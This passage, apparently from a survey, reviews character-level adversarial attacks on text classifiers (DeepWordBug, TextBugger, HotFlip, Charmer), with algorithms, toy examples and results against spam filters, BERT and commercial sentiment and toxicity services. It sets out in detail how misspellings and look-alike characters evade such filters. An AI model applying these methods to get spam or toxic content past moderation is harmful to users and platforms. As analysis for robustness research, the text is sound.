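| Combined | 48.1% | 64% | 75.4% | 30% |

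The headline figures are an average loss of 68% for the LSTM and 48% for the CNN (48.58% before rounding). Each comes from the score that worked best against that network. An attacker who didn't know the type of network would probably do best with Replace-1, which is nearly the best score against the LSTM and by far the best against the CNN.

However, thirty edits can remove 30 words from the LSTM's input but only 30 characters from the CNN's, which is about 3% of an average Enron email if it has roughly a thousand characters. That may be why the attack guided by Replace-1 hurt the CNN least on Enron out of the eight datasets. Enron is also an exception to the general claim that the scores beat the gradient, because the gradient did more damage to the CNN there than any of the four scores did.

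The same attack worked better on reviews. With Replace-1, the CNN's accuracy at classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable fell from 95.2% to 46.4% on Amazon and from 95.3% to 42.8% on Yelp. For predicting star ratings, its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 25.6% on Amazon and from 63.5% to 27.6% on Yelp, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five ratings.

When an attack succeeded, the network usually gave the wrong label a high probability. In 90% of the successful attacks on the LSTM with Enron emails, that probability was above 0.9, so setting aside low-confidence cases would catch few of these texts. The loan advertisement, at 0.86, is one of the less extreme results.

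The workshop paper has different data and different figures. It covers only Enron and the IMDB film reviews, allows 20 misspelled words per text, and uses LSTMs that process text in one direction or both. Its best-known results, a fall from 99% to 40% on Enron and from 87% to 26% on IMDB, are for the network that works in both directions:

| Choice of words | IMDB accuracy | Enron accuracy |
|---|---|---|
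| No attack | 86.7% | 98.8% |
| Random | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| Delete-1 | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| Head | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Tail | 33.2% | 69.9% |
| Combined | 25.8% | 40.0% |

(Delete-1 is like Replace-1, except that it removes the word instead of putting UNK in its place.)

The two versions differ on which score is best. On the Enron emails in the workshop paper, Head and Tail were barely better than picking words at random, and only their combination did serious damage. In the longer version, Tail alone did far more damage than the combination. The networks, the emails and the budget all changed between the versions, so it is hard to say why the results differ, and the ranking of the scores deserves little weight.

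### The word matters more than the typo

Random typos barely affected most of the word-level networks, even at 30 per text. The median loss over the eight datasets was 2.6%, and the average without Enron was about 3.5%. Most texts evidently contain enough other evidence for the network to keep its label, and an attack succeeds by removing the few words that most affect the decision.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is not a good measure of a word's importance, probably because it describes the effect of a tiny change to the word's embedding, whereas a misspelling replaces the whole embedding with that of UNK. Replace-1 measures the effect of this replacement directly.

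The kind of typo made little difference. On AG's News, which has four topics, a word-level LSTM was 88.5% accurate without an attack. Its accuracy under attack was:

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Substitute a letter | 12.3% |
| Insert a letter | 12.3% |
| Delete a letter | 14.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% |

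That is expected, since nearly all these misspellings become UNK. Swaps alter at most 15 words instead of 30, yet they are only 2.5 points less effective than substitutions, so the first 15 words on the list must account for most of the damage. By comparison, the choice of score made a difference of 30 points on Enron. The attack worked about equally well on networks with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words.

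### Does it get spam through?

The method assumes that the classifier treats UNK as neutral. Gao and colleagues checked this for the Enron data and found that 70% of the unknown words occur in spam. Every misspelling therefore counts as evidence of spam, and they write that the attack works better at making legitimate email look like spam than at making spam look legitimate, which is the spammer's goal.

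If the spam and the legitimate mail contained equal numbers of words, a simple filter that adds up weights would give UNK a weight of about ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In the first toy classifier, the misspelled "free refinance" got past only if UNK's weight was below 0.75. At 0.85, the message would have a spam probability of 0.55 and the filter would catch it. Misspelling still helps the spammer when the original word is much stronger evidence of spam than UNK is, as "news" and "thousands" together must have been in the loan advertisement.

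The skew probably comes partly from the legitimate mail. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, the 2006 paper that introduced the collection, took that mail from particular Enron employees. A few people at one company use the same names and terms repeatedly, and these are likely to enter the vocabulary. Spam from many senders has fewer words in common, and some of its words are deliberately misspelled. A filter trained on the mail of millions of users might show a weaker skew, since their legitimate messages also contain many unfamiliar names and typos.

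The skew may also explain an odd result, although Gao and colleagues do not make the connection. The word-level network lost 30% of its accuracy on Enron to random typos, about eight times its average loss on the other datasets. If unknown words suggest spam, 30 random misspellings could cause many legitimate emails to be classified as spam, whichever words they changed. The CNN has no unknown-word token, and it lost 11% of its accuracy to random edits on Enron, no more than its average. The attack on the CNN replaces letters with a space character, which is also less skewed towards spam.

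This makes it hard to tell from the fall in accuracy how much spam got through. The workshop paper used 3,672 legitimate emails and 1,500 spam messages. If the test emails had the same proportions, a network that labelled every message as spam would be right 29% of the time. Accuracy could therefore have fallen to 40% without any spam reaching an inbox. The loan advertisement does show that some spam can get past the network.

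In another test, Gao and colleagues separated the results by label. Accuracy fell to 20% on the negative class but only to 60% on the positive class. They suggest that the skew of the unknown-word token (UNK) may be the cause. If "positive" means spam, as it usually does in work on filters, the network still caught 60% of the altered spam.

However, the paper's example of a legitimate email doesn't make the reverse attack look easy. The sender asks "would you have an objection to mapping the east texas gas system" to one price curve rather than another. DeepWordBug altered 14 of the 23 words, with a total edit distance of about 21, and the result begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an". The spam score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. Fewer changes might have been enough, since the program does not stop when the label changes, but the loan advertisement needed only two. Both examples are hand-picked, so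 they don't show which direction is easier in general.

Hotoğlu and colleagues later tested Replace-1 on a larger and more balanced set of Enron emails. They set the budget as a share of the corpus instead of a number of edits per message, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. Still, the differences between their own attacks on an LSTM are informative:

| Change to the chosen words | Accuracy |
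|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| Substitute letters | 97.1% |
| Swap letters | 97.0% |
| Delete the word | 96.7% |
| Insert letters | 96.1% |
| Delete letters | 92.6% |
| Replace the word with UNK | 82.5% |

Most of the typos did about as much harm as deleting the word. If every misspelled word had become UNK, the typos should have done about as much harm as the last row. Perhaps the software that prepared the text dropped unknown words, as some of the sentiment classifiers in Pajola and Conti's experiments did. So DeepWordBug's results on spam depend on whether the filter keeps unknown words and which label those words push it towards. One of Pruthi and colleagues' defences addresses the second issue by replacing unrecognised words with "a", which is about equally common in both classes.

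### Transfer to other classifiers

A spammer who queries a substitute classifier gains something only if the altered texts also mislead the real filter. Gao and colleagues tested such transfer with four word-level networks, two LSTMs and two BiLSTMs. One of each kind started with random word embeddings and the other with embeddings from earlier training on other text. The workshop paper gives the accuracy of each network on reviews with 20 misspelled words:

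| Network the attack queried | LSTM | BiLSTM | LSTM, pretrained | BiLSTM, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 41.6% | 37.5% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
| BiLSTM | 38.2% | 25.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| LSTM, pretrained | 39.1% | 30.9% | 41.4% | 44.7% |
| BiLSTM, pretrained | 40.7% | 32.6% | 45.1% | 44.6% |

The altered texts transferred well between networks. The plain LSTM did slightly worse on reviews altered to fool any of the other three networks than on reviews altered to fool it. A network's own scores are evidently not an especially good guide to its weaknesses, since other networks' scores worked equally well. Transfer was poorest from the plain LSTM to the networks with pretrained embeddings, which still labelled 58% to 61% of the reviews correctly. In the longer version of the paper, the attacks lowered the target networks' accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

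However, these networks are similar in that they all do the same task and turn unfamiliar words into UNK, so the attack transfers as long as the same words matter most to their predictions. A filter with a subword tokenizer would receive fragments of the misspelled words instead.

Hotoğlu and colleagues provide some evidence on that case. They used an LSTM filter to give each word a spam score on its own, as if it were a complete message:

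spam weight of xᵢ = F(xᵢ)

This takes one query per word in the vocabulary, and the attacker can reuse the list for every message. The method ignores context, so it would miss the toy filter's bonus for "save thousands". It was still a much stronger attack than Replace-1 in their tests. In spam messages, they altered the words that the LSTM associated most strongly with spam, and in legitimate messages, those it associated least with spam. They then tried the same kinds of edit on six filters. Inserting letters reduced accuracy on Enron to 64.4% for the LSTM and 63.7% for DistilBERT, which uses word pieces. Accuracy was 85.4% for a transformer that they trained from scratch and between 77% and 80% for the other three filters.

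DistilBERT's result surprised the researchers, who suggest that pretrained models are very sensitive to noisy text. The result shows that a word-level network can pick out words whose misspelling also harms a subword model. The edits were heavier than DeepWordBug's, though, altering about 30% of the letters in each chosen word. For example, inserting letters turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost".

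### Different attacks under one name

Many later papers run DeepWordBug from a toolkit instead of the original program, and the toolkits have changed the attack. The version in TextAttack tries all four kinds of typo on each word and keeps the one that works best. It also leaves stopwords alone and never edits the same word twice, but it keeps the edit distance limit of 30. Choosing the best typo for each word gives this version an advantage over the original against models that use word pieces or characters.

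The version in OpenAttack, another toolkit, differs even more from the original. By default, it changes only five words, replacing a random letter in each with a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "е", so there may be no visible misspelling. It ranks words by Replace-1 unless the user chooses another score. With Head, Tail or Combined, the code sorts the words from lowest to highest score and alters the first ones, which matter least.

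## TextBugger: choosing the best alteration for each word

DeepWordBug carefully selects which words to alter, but it picks the typos at random. Li and colleagues presented TextBugger at a network security conference in February 2019. It tries several alterations of each chosen word and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, stopping as soon as the label changes. One of its alterations replaces the whole word, so its results don't measure character-level obfuscation alone.

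### From sentences to words

The black-box version needs a classifier that returns a confidence score. It works in four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences and submit each one separately. Discard the sentences that get a different label from the whole text, and sort the rest by their score for the correct label.
2. Take the top sentence and score each of its words by deleting it.
3. Take the highest-scoring word, make up to five altered versions of it, try each in the full text, and keep the one that lowers the score most.
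4. Give up if the new text is no longer similar enough to the original. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise alter the next word, and move to the next sentence when the words run out.

If F is the classifier's confidence in the correct label and w₁ … wₘ are the words of a sentence, the score in step 2 is

score of wⱼ = F(w₁ … wₘ) − F(w₁ … wⱼ₋₁ wⱼ₊₁ … wₘ)

Li and colleagues begin with sentences because most sentences in a review describe facts, and the opinion usually depends on a few of them.

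The five alterations have different rules:

| Alteration | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | Only in words of fewer than six letters | awful → aw ful |
| Delete a letter | Never the first or last | cliches → clichs |
| Swap neighbouring letters | Only in words of more than four letters, and never the first or last | foolish → fooilsh |
| Replace a character | With one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard | foolish → fo0lish |
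| Replace the word | With one of its five nearest neighbours among word embeddings | foolish → silly |

TextBugger doesn't insert spaces into long words because they might split into two real words. The paper's own examples don't always follow these rules. One changes "foolish" to "f oolish", although the word is too long for a space, and another moves the last letter of a four-letter swear word.

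For whole-word replacements, Li and colleagues used GloVe, a public set of word embeddings. They avoided another set, word2vec, because it placed "better" close to "worst", and swapping those would reverse a review's meaning. They write that GloVe's neighbours are guaranteed to be similar in meaning. That seems too strong, since GloVe also learns from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often share contexts. Some replacements barely change the word, such as "no" to "No", which still affected the classifier's prediction. They suspect that the embeddings treat capitalised words as separate entries.

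### A toy review

A toy sentiment classifier adds up word weights like the earlier spam filter and has no bias. A higher sum means that a review is more likely to be negative. The weights are +1.5 for "weak", +1.2 for "weaker", +1.0 for "dull", +1.3 for "boring", −0.5 for "fine", −0.4 for "we", +0.2 for UNK and 0 for all other words. The review "The cast is fine. The script is weak and the jokes are dull." has a sum of 2.0, so the probability that it is negative is 0.88.

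The program discards the first sentence because, on its own, it has a probability of 0.38, which makes it positive. The second sentence has a probability of 0.92. Deleting "weak" lowers this probability by 0.19 and deleting "dull" lowers it by 0.11, so the program starts with "weak". The table gives the probability for the full review after each alteration. The "dull" columns assume the program has already chosen an alteration for "weak".

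| Alteration | "weak" | Probability | "dull" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | we ak | 0.57 | du ll | 0.43 |
| Delete a letter | wek | 0.67 | dul | 0.38 |
| Swap letters | Too short | | Too short | |
| Replace a character | we@k | 0.67 | du1l | 0.38 |
| Replace the word | weaker | 0.85 | boring | 0.65 |

Inserting a space works best for "weak" because the classifier scores "we" as slightly positive. For "dull", a space works less well than a typo because it produces two unknown tokens instead of one. TextBugger keeps "we ak" and either "dul" or "du1l", and the classifier then labels the review positive.

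The program alters every word it processes. If every alteration would raise the score for the correct label, it makes the one that raises the score least.

### The white-box version

With access to the model's parameters, TextBugger skips the sentences and ranks all the words in the text at once. The score of a word xᵢ is a derivative:

C(xᵢ) = ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

TextBugger estimates how much a slight change in the word's embedding would change the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Each embedding in these models has 300 numbers, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine the 300 derivatives into one score. The program then chooses among the five alterations as before.

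Gao and colleagues found the gradient a poor predictor of which words matter. TextBugger relies on it less than their gradient-guided attack did, using it only to order the words. The program then measures the effect of each alteration, and it can continue down the list if altering the first few words isn't enough.

Li and colleagues attacked three models they had trained themselves. One was logistic regression, which, like the toy classifier, adds up weighted evidence. The other two, a CNN and an LSTM, took whole words as input.

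| Model | Reviews | Accuracy before attack | Success, random changes | Success, TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 82.1% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| Logistic regression | Rotten Tomatoes | 73.7% | 2.1% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| CNN | IMDB | 89.4% | 1.3% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| CNN | Rotten Tomatoes | 78.1% | 1.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 90.7% | 0.8% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
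| LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes | 80.1% | 1.8% | 80.2% | 10.2% |

The random attack almost never succeeded, although it changed 10% of the words, about as many as TextBugger changed in its least efficient case. Two attacks adapted from research on images succeeded 24% to 41% of the time. They calculate a harmful shift in a word's embedding and substitute the real word closest to the result.

Small differences in the table are unreliable, because another table in the paper lists 82.1% instead of 85.1% for the CNN on Rotten Tomatoes, and 88.2% instead of 80.2% for the LSTM. Li and colleagues conclude that the linear model, logistic regression, is easier to attack than the neural networks. That held for both sets of reviews, but on toxic comments the attack succeeded more often against the LSTM (94.8%) than against logistic regression (92.3%).

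### Two altered reviews

In the paper's best-known example, a Jodie Foster fan had high expectations for a film because it came between two of her Oscar-winning performances, but calls it terrible and the script weak. Amazon's sentiment service rated the review 100% negative. After TextBugger changed "Unfortunately" to "Unf0rtunately", "terrible" to "terrib1e" and "weak" to "wea k", the service rated it 89% positive.

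All three changes are in the last two sentences. The first two sentences contain only background and praise, so the program may have discarded them in step 1. A person still reads "terrib1e" as a judgment of the film, but the service could no longer recognise the three critical words, and much of what remained was about a favourite actor and her awards.

The other review, about summer camp comedies, needed six changes to go from 99.8% negative to 81.0% positive on the CNN. It opens with "I love these awful 80's summer camp movies", and once "awful" is split, the rest of that statement is positive. Both reviews contain a lot of praise, which probably made them easier to flip than a review with none.

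### Ten services and models

Li and colleagues ran the black-box version against nine online sentiment services and fastText, which Facebook had trained on Amazon product reviews.

| Target | IMDB: accuracy | IMDB: success | IMDB: words changed | Rotten Tomatoes: accuracy | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Rotten Tomatoes: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 76.7% | 86.9% | 3.8% |
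| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 84.0% | 98.8% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 67.5% | 96.8% | 4.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 73.9% | 95.7% | 4.8% |
| fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 89.5% | 65.5% | 3.9% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 91.7% | 4.2% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 72.3% | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 65.3% | 94.1% | 3.5% |
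| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 8.9% | 77.6% | 87.0% | 5.7% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 72.0% | 94.8% | 5.1% |

(The accuracy columns refer to unaltered reviews. The text of the paper says that the attack changed 7% of the words for Azure on Rotten Tomatoes, but the table has 4.2%.)

On Rotten Tomatoes, these shares amount to one or two words per review. On IMDB, they range from fewer than 3 words for Amazon to about 19 for TextProcessing. The attack on IMDB was least successful against Google and Mashape, but it would still have cut their accuracies to about 26% and 30%.

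Some services were easy to fool because they weren't very accurate to begin with. ParallelDots labelled barely half of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences correctly. It also has a neutral category, and TextBugger stops as soon as the service returns any label other than the correct one, so changing a negative review's label to "neutral" would presumably count as a success.

Review length had little effect on the success rate in tests on texts of up to 200 words. But for longer texts, the scores from Google and IBM shifted less, and the attack had to change more words to mislead IBM and Microsoft.

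The attack was less successful against systems that detect toxic comments. It succeeded on 58% to 82% of the comments across four such systems and a version of fastText trained for the task. Against one of them, Aylien's detector, it had to change 32% of the words.

These figures describe the services as they were in 2018. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, which replied that they would fix it in the next version.

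### Why the services had different weak points

TextBugger keeps whichever alteration works best for each word, so its mix of alterations gives some idea of how a service processes text. Inserted spaces were most common against Microsoft and Amazon, while replaced characters were most common against IBM and fastText. Deletions and whole-word replacements were relatively rare everywhere. For toxic comments, replaced characters were most common on all five systems.

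Li and colleagues suggest that replacing characters works well because the resulting spellings are rarer on the web than ordinary typos. A large set of word embeddings may therefore include "terible", with an embedding close to that of "terrible", but is less likely to include "terrib1e", which then becomes UNK.

That doesn't explain the spaces. A service that corrects odd characters within a word could still miss an inserted space, because it would have to recognize that two tokens belong together. The halves may also be words or fragments with their own effect on the score, like "we" in the toy review. Nobody outside the companies could check which explanation was right. When Pajola and Conti later tested Amazon's service, invisible characters had no effect on it. Software can safely delete those characters but not ordinary spaces, because that would run all the words together.

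Li and colleagues report that whole-word replacements were rare, because a replacement has to keep the meaning and still change the classifier's score a lot. Most of the attack's success therefore probably comes from changes to characters. None of their results tables excludes word replacements, so it is hard to be more exact.

### Was it a fair comparison with DeepWordBug?

TextBugger had a higher success rate than DeepWordBug against all ten targets, on both sets of reviews. The gap on IMDB was largest for TheySay, where DeepWordBug succeeded on 9.5% of the reviews and TextBugger on 94.3%. It was smallest for ParallelDots, where DeepWordBug succeeded on 79.6% and TextBugger on 92.0%.

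DeepWordBug had to change exactly 10% of the words. That was more than TextBugger changed on average against any of the ten targets, so too few edits can't be the whole explanation. But the fixed share meant that DeepWordBug couldn't continue when a review needed a few more changes, or stop once the label had changed. Later misspellings may have undone the effect of earlier ones.

Another difference is that DeepWordBug made one random typo in a word, whereas TextBugger chose among typos, spaces, look-alike characters and other words. Li and colleagues credit this choice for TextBugger's lead. Against a word-level model, though, choosing among typos should gain little, since Gao and colleagues found that the kind of typo had only a small influence there. TextBugger's lead against such a model would have to come from its other alterations or its stopping rule. The choice of typo matters more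 if a service uses word pieces or characters. Li and colleagues neither gave DeepWordBug the same stopping rule nor made TextBugger choose its alterations at random, so their results don't separate these effects.

TextBugger was also 5 to 15 times as fast as DeepWordBug on IMDB. Suppose a review has 216 words in 11 sentences of about 20 words each, and the attack has to change three words in one sentence. TextBugger would need about 11 queries to rank the sentences, 20 to rank the words and 15 to choose the alterations, or about 46 in all. DeepWordBug would need at least 216 to score every word. Fewer queries for long texts can't be the only reason for the difference in speed, because TextBugger was still 2 to 12 times as fast on Rotten Tomatoes, where most texts have just one sentence.

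### Later tests

Many later studies use TextAttack's version of the attack, which differs from the original. It ranks all the words in a text by the effect of deleting each one, without ranking the sentences first. It can insert a space into a word of any length, does not change stopwords, and replaces characters with Unicode homoglyphs instead of digits or characters from neighbouring keys. Results from this version therefore partly reflect the effect of homoglyphs.

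Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, used it to test BERT and Qwen2.5, a newer language model from Alibaba, after training both on film reviews:

| Model | Reviews | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes | 85.6% | 24.9% | 71% |
| BERT | SST | 92.1% | 30.4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | SST | 93.5% | 34.7% | 63% |

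Qwen2.5 was only slightly more robust than BERT. The attack needed just over 40 queries per sentence against BERT. TextFooler, which replaces whole words with synonyms, needed about twice as many but was much more effective, lowering BERT's accuracy on SST to 6.3%.

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) tested TextBugger against spam filters, which Li and colleagues had not done, and compared it with a new attack. TextBugger succeeded on 43% of the Enron emails and 66% of a set of Twitter messages, but it changed 47% of the words in the emails and 25% in the Twitter messages. The altered texts had an average similarity of about 0.6 to the originals, well below the minimum of 0.8 that Li and colleagues had set, so this was evidently a looser version of the attack.

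It also damaged 35% of the web links in the emails and 98% of those in the tweets, which a real spammer could not accept. Sabir and colleagues' attack leaves links alone. It succeeded on 33% of the Enron emails and changed 11% of the words.

### Weak transfer

Transfer matters because commercial services charge for queries or limit the number of free ones. Li and colleagues tested it with their three models. The table gives the success rates on reviews they altered for one of those models.

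| Altered to fool | Reviews | IBM | Microsoft | Google | fastText | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 14.5% | 24.8% | 15.1% | 18.8% | 19.0% |
| CNN | IMDB | 21.2% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 27.3% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Logistic regression | Rotten Tomatoes | 22.4% | 39.5% | 31.3% | 19.8% | 29.8% |
| CNN | Rotten Tomatoes | 25.3% | 28.2% | 21.0% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
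| LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes | 21.9% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 18.7% |

Li and colleagues call this a moderate degree of transfer, but it is far below what they achieved by querying the services directly. On IMDB, for example, the success rate against Amazon fell from 100% to at most 25%.

The features that make TextBugger efficient probably also make its attacks transfer less well to other models. It stops once the label changes, which can leave the text only just across the first model's threshold. It also chooses the alterations that work best on that model, and these may have little effect on another. DeepWordBug, which always uses its whole budget, transferred well in the tests by Gao and colleagues, although their networks were much more alike than the systems here.

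Sabir and colleagues found equally uneven transfer in spam detection. Enron emails altered to fool one network misled a character-level network in 51% of cases, but two word-level networks in only about 17%. Altered Twitter messages showed the reverse pattern, misleading the character-level network in 12% of cases and the word-level ones in 31% and 50%.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in a test of current systems. In *DecisionRobust*, they combined several attacks, including DeepWordBug but not TextBugger, to alter texts until they fooled Jev, a model that chooses among options supplied with each request. They then gave the same texts to five other models of this kind. They also counted successes more strictly, accepting an altered text only if two separate language models still gave it the correct label.

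By the strict count, the attacks on film reviews succeeded in 73.5% of cases against Jev and in 17% to 39% against the other models. For spam text messages, the figures were 64.6% and 10% to 44%. Without the check, 65% to 78% of the attacks on film reviews appeared to transfer to the other models. Some of those edits had probably changed the meaning of the review, in which case the other models were right to change their labels too.

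## HotFlip and Charmer: searching for the smallest edit

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank words by how much the classifier relies on them and then alter the highest-ranked ones, but the most damaging edit may be to a word further down the list. In a film-review sentence expressing hope that "nolan" is about to have a major career, an attack called Charmer changed the name to "no$an", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. A ranking that removes one word at a time would probably have put the name near the bottom, because a director's name is weak evidence of whether a review is favourable. But BERT's tokenizer splits words at punctuation marks, so the edit put the word "no" into the model's input.

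Edits also interact, which a list drawn up at the start can't reflect. In the toy spam filter with a bonus for "save thousands", misspelling "save" lowers the spam probability by 0.31 on its own, but by only 0.17 after a typo in "thousands".

A search compares the effects of individual edits and measures them again after making each one. The many possible edits make this difficult. HotFlip estimates their effects from the model's gradients, while Charmer tests a shortlist by querying the classifier.

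### HotFlip: estimating every substitution at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacks character-level classifiers whose parameters the attacker can read. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, in which that character's entry is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing *a* with *b* therefore changes *a*'s entry from 1 to 0 and *b*'s entry from 0 to 1.

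Let J be the model's loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. For each position in the text, the gradient has one number per character, which tells how fast J would change with that entry of the one-hot vector. The estimated gain from a "flip", as they call a substitution, is the difference between two of these numbers:

gain(a → b) = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

Suppose a toy classifier receives the word "dull", and its alphabet has only d, k, l and u. The middle columns give the gradient for each letter at each position.

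| Position | d | k | l | u | Best flip | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (d) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 | lull | 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 |
| 2 (u) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | dlll | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 3 (l) | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | duul | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| 4 (l) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | dulk | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

The first row has the largest gain, but HotFlip rejects "lull" because it is a real word and picks "duul" instead. HotFlip gets all 12 estimates from one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas an attacker who could only submit texts would need 12 queries.

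The estimates assume that the loss changes linearly, which is only roughly true for a change as large as swapping one character for another. Gao and colleagues had poor results with gradients, but used them only to decide what to change. HotFlip also uses gradients to choose the replacement, and recomputes them after every flip.

To combine several flips, HotFlip uses beam search. At each step it keeps the best few altered texts (ten in the experiments), estimates the gains from changing each of them further, and keeps the ten with the highest total gain. A flip that looks second-best at first can therefore still become part of the best pair. With a beam of width b and r flips, this takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every substitution directly would take about b × r forward passes multiplied by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. For eight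 flips in a 200-character text with 27 possible characters and a beam width of ten, HotFlip needs about 80 passes in each direction, while direct testing needs about 432,000 forward passes.

HotFlip treats an insertion as a run of flips, because every later letter in the word moves one place to the right. To turn "weak" into "wzeak", it replaces "e" with "z", "a" with "e", "k" with "a", and the empty place after the word with "k". It adds up the four gains and divides by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, so that runs don't score higher merely for being longer. Deletions work the same way, except that later letters move one place to the left.

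Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News against a network that builds word representations from characters, letting the attack change up to 10% of the characters. It succeeded on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required the network to give the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of its edits were substitutions, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

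In the best-known example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made a network classify a news item about the township of Soweto celebrating "in a mood of optimism" as science news, with a probability of 95%. The label was easy to change because the network had originally given the correct one a probability of only 57%.

The network's representations of altered words give some idea of why one letter can matter so much. After "local" became "loral", the words with the most similar representations were "moral" and "coral", and after "talk" became "taln", they were "tall" and "tale". A word-level model would have replaced both misspellings with UNK, but this network treated them as variants of other words. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose examples in which the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so these examples don't show how often this happens.

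People had much less trouble. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sorted 300 original and 300 altered news items by topic, and their median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered ones.

### Charmer: a shortlist of positions

HotFlip needs a gradient for each character, so it works only on models that take characters as tokens. BERT's tokenizer converts characters into tokens before they reach the network. Changing one letter can replace one token with three, and that step has no gradient. Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids the problem by using only the classifier's scores.

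It begins by putting a blank before, after and between all the characters, so that "dull" becomes "_d_u_l_l_". Every single edit is now a replacement in one of these nine positions:

| Replacement | Kind of edit | Result after removing blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with letter (position 4, "u" with "x") | Substitution | dxll |
| Blank with letter (position 3, with "x") | Insertion | dxull |
| Letter with blank (position 6 or 8) | Deletion | dul |

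A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions. If the alphabet has A characters, each position allows at most A + 1 replacements, counting the blank. The film-review sentences in SST have 213.72 positions on average and use 55 different characters, so a sentence of average length allows up to about 12,000 single edits.

Charmer reduces this number by testing positions before it tests characters:

1. Put a space in each position in turn, or remove the space if there already is one, and record how far the scores move towards a wrong label.
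2. Keep the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. Try every character and the blank in those positions, and keep the most harmful result.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat the process on the altered text, up to a limit of ten edits for film reviews.

The effect is the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the correct one, and the label changes once this difference exceeds zero. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the best position in step 2. The table compares the number of texts each method may have to test for an average SST sentence.

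| Search | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible text | 12,000 | 146 million |
| Charmer | 1,330 | 2,670 |
| Charmer-Fast | 270 | 540 |

Even the shortlist requires many queries compared with the earlier attacks. TextBugger needed just over 40 queries per sentence against BERT in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

A shortlist could miss the best edit. The follow-up paper *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) compares Charmer with an exhaustive search on small character-level networks. With one edit per sentence, Charmer lowered accuracy on SST to 39.68%, 45.26% and 48.81% for three versions of the network, and the exhaustive search lowered it to 39.68%, 45.22% and 48.78%. On full news articles, the exhaustive search took more than ten times as long. It was too slow to run with two edits, so it is unknown how close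 Charmer comes to the best pair. The researchers had also trained these networks so that a small edit could change the output only slightly, which may make them easier to search than BERT.

Gradients can still make the search faster, but less effective. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a version of Charmer that blends the embeddings of all the candidate texts, adjusts the proportions by following the gradient, and then picks the text with the largest share. Because the blend doesn't correspond to any real text, the text picked this way may not fool the classifier. On SST, this version took 1.09 seconds per sentence instead of 1.27, but it succeeded on 97.5% of sentences instead of all of them and needed 2.68 edits on average instead of 1.47.

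### Results on film reviews

The next table compares attacks on a BERT model trained on SST. Edit distances are averages, and times are in seconds per sentence on one graphics processor.

| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Edit distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 100.0% | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| Charmer-Fast | Characters | 100.0% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Characters | 90.9% | 2.22 | 4.86 |
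| DeepWordBug | Characters | 81.4% | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 68.5% | 5.97 | 1.75 |
| TextFooler | Words | 95.2% | 17.17 | 0.90 |
| TextGrad | Words | 94.0% | 21.61 | 19.94 |

With only one edit allowed, Charmer's success rate was 64%. Its rules are looser than those in Pruthi's attack, since it can edit the first letter of a word, insert punctuation, or change the same word twice. Punctuation marks were among its most common insertions. But under rules similar to Pruthi's, it still succeeded on 96.7% of the sentences, with 1.86 edits on average.

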